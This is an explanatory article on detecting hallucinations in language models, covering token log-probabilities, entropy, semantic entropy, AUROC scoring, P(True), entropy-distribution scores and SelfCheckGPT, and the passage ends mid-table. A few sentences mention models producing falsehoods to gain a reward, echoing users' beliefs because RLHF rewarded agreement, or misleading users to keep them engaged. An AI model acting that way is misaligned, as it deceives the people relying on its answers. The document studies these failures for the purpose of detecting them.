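# Token probabilities, sampling consistency and semantic entropy as signs of hallucination in language models

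## Hallucination, model probabilities and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output is almost always fluent but sometimes false. Researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a *hallucination*. Examples include wrong dates, citations to nonexistent papers, and confident but unfounded accounts of what a protein does. False passages look just like true ones, so one line of research looks for warning signs in the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced and in the answers it gives when asked the same question again. A hallucination detector turns such a sign into a score for each answer, with higher scores for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

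In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Even without knowing the real date, a reader can tell that at least two of the answers are wrong because they all differ.

### How a model produces an answer

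A model reads and writes *tokens*: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*, which the model's operator sets. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is drawn about one time in five. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position.

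Asking a model the same question twice can give two answers. The probabilities for the first token are the same both times, but the tokens drawn can differ, and an early difference affects the rest of the answer because each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. Programmers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities (*logprobs*), which they can add instead of multiplying.

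*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when $K$ outcomes are equally likely. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use a toy vocabulary of four tokens with raw scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives the tokens' probabilities at three temperatures and the entropy calculated from them. The maximum entropy for four tokens is 1.39.

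| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

The raw scores are the same in every row, so an entropy value means little without the temperature used to compute it. The value also depends on whether an outcome is a single token, a complete answer or, in semantic entropy, a meaning shared by several differently worded answers.

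In principle, a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding and removes the variation between runs, but in practice some variation often remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature zero, which produced 80 distinct texts. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This slightly changes the results, which can change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Neither version is false, so a detector that counted every change of wording as doubt would have raised a false alarm.

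### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training, which usually has several stages. *Pretraining* fits the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text and produces a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on example requests paired with good responses. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the language model using the same kind of preference data, but without the second model. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as the solution to an equation or code that passes its tests.

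Developers call all training after pretraining *post-training*, and not every model goes through every stage. Each stage changes the model's weights and so its token probabilities. A token probability of 0.9 may not be equally good evidence of a correct answer in a base model and a chat model, and RLHF in particular can weaken the link between probability and correctness.

### Confabulation and other errors

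Resampling exposed the invented birthdays because the model invented a new one each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call this kind of error a *confabulation*, meaning a claim that is wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect answer, KRAS G12D, under identical instructions.

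Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from errors with other causes. A model may have learned a falsehood from its training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which a model that has learned it can repeat in every sample. A model may also fail systematically at some kind of reasoning, or produce a falsehood in pursuit of a reward, which Farquhar and colleagues call "lying". In all these cases, the samples can agree perfectly even though they are wrong.

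The text of a false answer does not show why the model produced it. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." A model might produce this sentence because it lacks accurate information, because RLHF rewarded agreement with what users already believe, or because the false belief serves an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. Telling these causes apart takes further evidence, such as whether the behaviour changes when the incentives change.

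Resampling also doesn't always distinguish between the categories. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Being wrong every time suggests a systematic failure of reasoning, but the answers varied as they would in a confabulation. Disagreement among samples is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer but weaker evidence about why it is wrong.

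Researchers also disagree about what "confabulation" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use it in almost the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, for an error that survives every rephrasing, change of instruction and decoding setting they try. If any of these recovers the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. By their definitions, the Sotorasib error is a semantic illusion because another sample gives the correct target. The error about Kalai's birthday could be a confabulation in both senses if no variant of the question ever produced the right date. The benchmark *ReFACT* (2025) uses the word in a third sense, for fluent and plausible text with subtle factual errors. Farquhar and colleagues' definition is the useful one for work on resampling because it picks out the errors that resampling can expose.

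Kim and colleagues also want to exclude "I don't know" from hallucinations because it warns the reader. They surveyed researchers who had published papers on hallucination. Of the 24 who answered, 23 agreed that the two should be distinguished, and 4 had done so in their own work. The distinction affects detection results because a method can seem effective by flagging answers that already admit doubt.

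### What a detector can see

Users who see only a model's text can ask a question many times and compare the answers. Those who also receive the token probabilities can score a single answer without repeating the question. Anyone who has the weights, either because they own the model or because its developer published them, can also examine its internal computations.

At each layer, a model represents each token position as a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. This vector is called the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a hidden state to predict a label, such as whether the answer is right. In the simplest common form, logistic regression, the probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the weights requires examples with known labels. Farquhar and colleagues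 trained such a probe as a baseline, using 400 questions from each dataset. The scores for the next token are a fixed function of the last layer's hidden state at the current position. That state therefore contains all the information in the next-token probabilities, and comparing probes with probability-based detectors tests whether hidden states contain further information about whether an answer is true.

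The provider often decides how much access users have. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, it did not expose output probabilities, so they used a variant of their method that needs only the generated text. More recently, users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models", though one of them still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Control over sampling has narrowed too. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets. Users can still resample in such a case, but only at the provider's chosen setting.

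### Ranking answers by risk

Suppose a detector gives risk scores to eight answers, and someone then checks each answer against a reference. The numbers are made up.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Checked | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |

The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Three wrong and five right answers make 15 pairs. Wrong answers A and B each have a higher risk score than all five right answers, and E has a higher score than three of them, so the AUROC is 13/15, or 0.87. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one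 gets 1.

The AUROC in these studies usually measures how well a method detects wrong answers, whatever made them wrong. Farquhar and colleagues note that their evaluation counts errors learned from training data as well as confabulations, and they treat their scores as a lower bound on how well their method detects confabulations alone.

*Rejection accuracy* is closer to what a user would notice. It is the system's accuracy on the questions that remain after it refuses those with the riskiest answers. In the example, accuracy with no refusals is 5 out of 8, or 63%. Refusing A and B raises it to 5 out of 6, or 83%. Refusing C and D as well lowers it to 3 out of 4, or 75%, because both answers were right. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the accuracies at all cut-offs in one number, the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). Unlike the AUROC, the AURAC depends heavily on the model's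 accuracy before any refusals. If a model is right nine times out of ten, even random refusals leave its accuracy at about 90%.

A model can also decline to answer on its own, but plain accuracy doesn't reflect the benefit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly ahead on plain accuracy, but of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right. The models differ in more than their willingness to decline, so this gap doesn't measure only how well they choose which questions to decline.

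### Ranking is not calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* when it matches how often answers are correct, so that answers scored at 70% are right 70% of the time. A calibrated score can still be poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. One detector assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and a cut-off at 0.97 removes all the errors. But it is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 97% when only 60% of the answers are right, and none of the answers it scores at 0.95 are right. A second detector assigns 0.60 to all ten answers. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, because 60% of the answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot help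 anyone decide which answers to refuse.

The first detector is much easier to repair. An engineer with some checked answers can map 0.99 and 0.95 onto more realistic values, and this leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as the scores stay in the same order. Rescaling cannot separate the second detector's ten identical scores. Good ranking is enough for a system that only has to send its riskiest tenth of answers to a human reviewer, but a system that tells a doctor an answer is "70% likely to be correct" also needs calibration.

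Good calibration does not make the answers true, either. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Its confidence in whichever date it produces is about 0.3%, which is exactly how often it will be right, so it is well calibrated but almost always wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a general result of this kind for pretrained models. Their calibration condition concerns the distribution of generated text, not the confidence attached to one answer. For arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern, a model that meets the condition must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, even if those data contain no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, Kalai and colleagues, in a later paper,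 expect a base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. OpenAI argues that hallucination is still not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

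## Reading confidence from the token probabilities of one answer

The hallucination scores that need the least computation use only the token probabilities of a single answer, so a developer can calculate them for every answer a system gives.

### Four scores from one generation

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the token at position $t$ of an answer, given the question and the tokens before it, and let $N$ be the number of tokens. The *sequence log-probability* is the sum of the logprobs:

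$$\ln P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t$$

It measures how likely the model was to write exactly this text. The *length-normalised* log-probability divides the sum by the number of tokens and measures how predictable the answer was per token:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t$$

Researchers often report the mean log-probability as *perplexity*, the exponential of minus the mean. If every token has probability 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Perplexity falls as the mean log-probability rises, so the two measures rank answers identically from most to least predictable and have the same AUROC.

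A detector can also look only at the least likely token:

$$p_{\min} = \min_{t}\, p_t$$

A single token that the model considered improbable is then enough to raise the alarm, however predictable the rest of the answer was.

These scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer. *Mean token entropy* also takes account of the alternatives at each position. It averages $H_t$, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position $t$, over the whole answer:

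$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t$$

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". With probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold", the entropy is 0.90. If "raise" keeps its 0.6 and "cut" takes the remaining 0.4, the entropy falls to 0.67. If forty other words share the 0.4 equally, it rises to 2.15. The probability of "raise" is 0.6 in all three cases, so the other scores would be the same.

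### The length problem

The table applies the scores to three made-up answers. It leaves out entropy, which depends on the alternatives as well.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Mean log-probability | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.9 | 0.59 | −0.105 | 0.9 |
| 20 tokens at 0.9 | 0.12 | −0.105 | 0.9 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.070 | 0.3 |

Each token in the first two answers has the same probability, but the longer answer is only about a fifth as probable as the shorter one. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a detector that uses this probability without adjusting for length tends to flag long answers. The mean log-probability is the same for both answers.

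*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic's language models, uses the mean log-probability per token instead of the sum. Harder programming problems need longer solutions, so a sum would have mixed the model's uncertainty with the length of the solution. Length distorts many detection benchmarks in a similar way. The mean gave some indication of whether an answer was correct. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, correct answers tended to have higher means than wrong ones. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the model did badly on every problem where its most probable solution had a very low mean.

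Farquhar and colleagues interpret dividing by length as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They use the method because it has had some success in experiments, including their own preliminary ones, but they write that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature".

Averaging token log-probabilities is hard to justify because a longer answer is only sometimes more likely to contain an error. A biography that makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, has only a 36% chance of being entirely right. Its length is therefore evidence about whether it contains an error, and the mean discards that evidence. But an answer can also be long because it opens with "Thank you for your question", which adds tokens and no claims. The sum treats every token as a new risk and the mean treats extra length as no risk, so which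 is more accurate depends on whether the extra tokens add claims.

The mean also hides uncertainty about a single token. Suppose a model can give either of two twenty-token answers. Their first tokens differ and have probability 0.5 each, and every later token has probability 1. The average token probability of each answer, computed as the exponential of the mean log-probability, is 0.97. These two averages add up to more than one, so they cannot be the probabilities of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues had to rescale their length-normalised values for this reason before computing an entropy from them. In the table, the answer with one doubtful token has the best mean of the three, and only the least-likely-token score ranks it as the riskiest.

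### Wording and the tokens that carry the answer

A second problem would remain even if every answer had the same length. We can see it in two made-up questions and the probabilities that a model assigns to complete answers.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Vienna? | "The Danube" 0.45 | "The Danube River" 0.45 | 0.10 |
| When did the town's bridge open? | "In 1912" 0.45 | "In 1913" 0.45 | 0.10 |

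Each listed answer has a sequence probability of 0.45. The entropy over complete strings is also the same for both questions, 0.95 if "anything else" counts as one answer. But the model gives the Danube a total probability of 0.90 under its two names, while it gives two different years equal probability. Counting the two names as one answer lowers the entropy of the first question to 0.33, and the entropy of the second stays at 0.95. Semantic entropy makes this correction by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

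Farquhar and colleagues found the same failure in real output. A Llama 2 model answered a question about refineries and mills with several sentences that all placed them in the industrial sector of construction. String-level entropy flagged the answer as a confabulation because the wording varied. This "naive" entropy, which they computed from ten length-normalised samples per question, had an average AUROC of 0.691 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. It contains information about errors, but variation in phrasing adds noise.

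Without a list of options, a model may split probability between different wordings of a correct answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token and the model saw all the options before choosing.

In free text, the wording also affects which tokens matter. In "The target of Sotorasib is KRAS G12C", only the final letter distinguishes the correct target from KRAS G12D. Suppose the model divides its probability evenly between two tokens at one position and puts almost all of it on a single token everywhere else. An even split between "The" and "Sotorasib" at the first token concerns only word order, while one between "C" and "D" at the last token concerns the fact itself. All four scores are the same in both cases because none of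 them depends on the order of the values they combine.

The least-likely-token score is especially sensitive to harmless splits, such as the near-tie between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in the Feynman texts. A detector could give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, list one such method, SAR, which weights uncertainty by relevance. SAR needs several samples and a separate similarity function, so it loses the main advantage of single-answer scores. Alternatively, asking the model for only the name or number removes most of the filler. Locating the tokens that hold the answer also matters for probes on hidden states.

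### Using more of the entropy distribution

An average also doesn't show how the uncertainty is spread across tokens. An answer whose tokens all have an entropy of 0.5 can have the same mean as one with most tokens near zero and a few very high. Villani and colleagues at JPMorganChase tested whether the distribution of token entropies reveals errors that the mean misses.

Their method starts with answers that a judge has labelled correct. It pools the token entropies of all these answers and builds a function $\hat{F}_0(z)$, the share of pooled entropies that are no higher than $z$. For a new answer, it takes the mean entropy $\bar{H}$ and the highest single entropy $H_{\max}$, looks up both in the reference distribution, and combines them in a *Calibrated Entropy Score* (CES):

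$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{H}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(H_{\max})}$$

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than 80% of the reference entropies and its maximum is higher than 99% of them, its score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.99}$, or 0.89. A version without labels pools the entropies of all the answers, assuming that most of them are correct.

Villani and colleagues ran ten instruction-tuned models on eight datasets of questions and mathematical problems. Six were open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the other four were GPT-4.1, two smaller versions of it and GPT-4o-mini. Most of the 80 pairs of model and dataset had 500 answers, and another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference.

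The entropy distributions of right and wrong answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. After the researchers removed the difference in means, the distributions differed significantly in all 80, so their shapes differ too. But the gaps were small, with a median of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test on thousands of pooled tokens can detect a gap too small to help classify a single answer.

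The median AUROC over the 80 combinations was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for plain mean entropy. The number of tokens in the answer alone reached 0.562. Applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each answer uses the whole distribution instead of two summaries of it, but this reached only 0.555 with labelled reference data and 0.526 without. Villani and colleagues suggest that a short answer has too few tokens for such a test. CES had the best AUROC of the seven single-answer scores in 43 of the 80 combinations, but its typical advantage over mean entropy was tiny. The dataset mattered much more than the choice between these two scores. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of mean entropy ranged from 0.574 on real Google queries to 0.781 on arithmetic word problems.

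Even the small advantage needs confirmation on new data, because the researchers used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to compute the AUROC. They also tried 44 ways of summarising the entropies and reported the one that ranked best, which could favour it by chance. Among the baselines, perplexity and mean entropy have the same AUROC to three decimal places on all eight datasets for the four Llama models and GPT-4o-mini. Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, while mean entropy uses the full distribution, so exact agreement is unlikely unless the code derived both from the same numbers. The results may therefore not show how perplexity based on the chosen tokens compares with mean entropy.

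Villani and colleagues also prove that the error rates of CES fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent draws from one distribution, and that wrong answers draw from a distribution with a higher mean and a higher maximum. Their bound on the false-alarm rate is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-2N(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean entropy in correct answers, $\mu$ is the cut-off and $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a cut-off 0.2 above the mean, and an answer of 128 tokens, the maximum length on six of the eight datasets. The bound then guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 93%. Bringing the guarantee down to 5% would take about 5,000 tokens. Actual false-alarm rates can be far lower than the bound, but the proof gives little assurance for answers of ordinary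 length. As the paper acknowledges, no test of this kind works when right and wrong answers have the same entropies, for example because the model learned from incorrect data.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*P(True)* is another approach to the wording problem. The developer shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of the token "A". The verdict is a single token, however many ways the original answer could be phrased. The method needs a second pass through the model, and the score describes the answer as a whole.

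Kadavath and colleagues first replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" to test whether a model could judge that every other option was wrong. Accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even their largest model was biased against choosing the new option. They then introduced P(True), which worked better because they asked the model about one proposed answer at a time.

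*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, almost all base models, on trivia, word prediction, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, separated right from wrong answers, and the separation generally improved with model size. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. The probability was unreliable when the prompt contained only a fixed set of six examples. It tended to lie near 50%, and on arithmetic it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Twenty examples from the same task improved the calibration but improved the AUROC less.

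Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the results on short answers, though less on long solutions. This version needs extra samples, so it is no longer a single-answer score. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. They suggest that a model may find its own answers hard to judge because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or because it is overconfident about them.

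P(True) has done less well in later tests. Farquhar and colleagues gave it ten sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, and its average AUROC was 0.698, barely above the 0.691 of naive entropy. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so they thought it might become more competitive in very capable models. Villani and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and report AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.58 for P(True) across 24 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of the 24, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning right answers tended to get lower P(True) values than wrong ones. Mean token entropy did better than P(True) in 21 of the 24.

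Model size alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two later studies, since Farquhar and colleagues also tested models with 7 billion parameters. The solved examples in their prompts may account for part of it. P(True) depends on how well a model follows an unusual format, so a result for one prompt and one model is weak evidence of how P(True) will perform with others. The 2022 results also came mostly from base models and may not hold for models trained with RLHF.

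### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Every score described so far, including P(True), depends on token probabilities that the provider may withhold. For the GPT-4.1 models and GPT-4o-mini, Villani and colleagues received probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, enough to approximate the entropy. As of late 2026, developers cannot count on getting even these from the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

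Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the fields that request logprobs as "ignored". A program that asks for logprobs therefore gets an answer without them and, in most cases, no error message.

Whether OpenAI provides logprobs depends on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, warns that supported settings differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models", which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user writes that OpenAI has not provided logprobs for any reasoning model since o1-preview. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got logprobs from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when the answer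 also had to follow a fixed JSON format. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in that format. According to OpenAI's forum index, the last post in that thread dates from January 2026, so it does not cover models that OpenAI has released since.

The evidence for Google's models also comes from users. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro suddenly began to fail with the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model". J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could not get logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash through either of Google's two services. The reports conflict on older models. J_Kvt still received logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user replying to the first developer wrote that logprobs had stopped working for 2.5 as well. In *Missing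 logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a user found the settings for logprobs in Google's older software interface but not in the newer one.

Pesaranghader and Li describe two substitutes for the answering model's token probabilities, though both measure something different. One is to run the finished answer through a separate open-weight model and compute the entropy there. This measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, and that model may know more or less than the first. The other is to ask the answering model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which requires only text.

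Even if providers returned logprobs for answers written after reasoning, the numbers would be hard to interpret. Each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it, and that text now includes the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that a bridge opened in 1912 in half of its runs and in 1913 in the other half. Once the reasoning has named a year, the model copies it into the answer with probability 0.99. Every run then shows a confident answer. The probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ across all possible reasoning texts $r$ is

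$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x)$$

which is about 0.5 for each year. The logprobs of the answer contain only the last factor. Estimating the 0.5 takes several complete runs, each with its own reasoning, and a comparison of the answers they reach.

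## Agreement among resampled answers

One way to detect possible hallucination is to sample N complete answers to the same prompt at a temperature above zero, compare them and treat disagreement as a warning sign. This requires only the generated text.

The method assumes that sampled answers agree when a model has learned a fact and vary when it hasn't. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about the player gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the name doesn't identify a particular person, so the probability spreads over many words and each sample may name a different profession. The assumption fails when a model repeats the same falsehood or when a question has several right answers.

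### Scoring ten answers

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne. The *majority share* is 6/10, or 0.6. Another measure is the share of pairs that agree. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 15 match on Canberra and 3 on Sydney, so the share is 18/45, or 0.4. Subtracting either number from 1 gives a risk score.

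Unlike the majority share, the share of agreeing pairs depends on how much the minority answers differ from one another. If the four minority answers had been four different cities, the majority share would still be 0.6, but only 15 of the 45 pairs would agree, or 0.33. If all four had been Sydney, 21 pairs would agree, or 0.47.

Both numbers describe the question, not any particular answer. A user who has received one answer needs to know the share of samples that agree with it, which is three in ten for "Sydney" and six in ten for "Canberra".

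### Deciding whether two answers agree

City names are easy to compare, but full sentences need a rule for deciding whether they agree. The rule that takes the least computation is word overlap, such as the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both together (the *Jaccard similarity*). By this measure, "Canberra is the capital" scores 0.6 against "Sydney is the capital", which contradicts it, because they share three of five words, but only 0.25 against "Canberra", which agrees with it.

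Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words. A separate model converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. This works for synonyms, but two sentences that differ only in a date can still have very similar vectors. An *entailment* model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Using a language model to check whether the texts agree is the most flexible option and usually takes the most computation.

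Long answers pose another problem because they can differ in what they include. *HalluScan* (2026) splits each of five answers into claims and averages the Jaccard similarity of the claims over every pair of answers. If one biography makes four claims and another repeats them and adds four more, their agreement is only 0.5, even though they don't contradict each other.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for answers of several sentences. The model writes a main response at temperature zero, then 20 samples at temperature 1. The method compares each sentence of the main response with every sample and gives the sentence its own risk score. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

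- The BERTScore version uses embeddings to find the most similar sentence in each sample, averages those similarities and subtracts the average from 1.
- The question-answering version writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the main response and the samples lead to the same answers.
- The n-gram version counts words or short word sequences across all the texts. Its best form flags a sentence by its rarest single word.
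- The NLI version averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompt version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and averages the results.

The last two treat missing information differently. Suppose three of 20 samples confirm a person's birthplace and the other 17 don't mention it. A strict judge answers "no" 17 times, which gives the sentence a risk of 0.85. A true detail that the model seldom mentions can therefore look invented. The NLI version measures contradiction, but it ignores the classifier's "neutral" option, so it divides the probability between entailment and contradiction even when a sample doesn't mention the detail.

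Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, as test data. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found 40% entirely wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences and agreed substantially on which were accurate (Cohen's kappa 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The results use the area under the precision–recall curve instead of the AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. A random detector's score equals the proportion of false sentences in the data, here 0.73, so these values are not comparable with AUROCs. The harder test in the table is to detect entirely wrong sentences, excluding passages that GPT-3 invented from start to finish. The last column gives the correlation between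 each method's passage scores and the human scores.

| Method | All false sentences | Harder test | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.297 | – |
| GPT-3 mean log-probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3 least likely token | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.578 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.582 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.611 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.647 |
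| NLI | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.741 |
| Prompt | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.783 |

The NLI and prompt versions clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. The other three used 20 extra sampled passages but were still worse at finding false sentences in general than a score based on each sentence's least likely token. The method used to compare the samples therefore matters as much as having them.

Manakul and colleagues also tried the workaround of reading token probabilities from a different model. With LLaMA-30B, the mean log-probability scored 0.754 on all false sentences, barely above chance. They then replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The prompt version's score hardly changed on all false sentences, at 0.936, but rose from 0.532 to 0.653 on the harder test. Agreement among samples was nearly as useful as a reference text when most of a passage was false,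 but less useful for finding invented claims in partly accurate passages.

### Later tests of SelfCheckGPT

These results come from one model, now superseded, writing one kind of text, and nearly three-quarters of its sentences contained errors. Researchers now use SelfCheckGPT as a baseline for newer detectors. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) uses the prompt version with 20 samples, and *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses the NLI version to balance performance against computation.

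*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets covering questions, summaries, mathematics, code and software tool use. The sampling methods all used the same five extra answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as right or wrong. The table shows average AUROCs over the 17 datasets.

| Method | Extra answers | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
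|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
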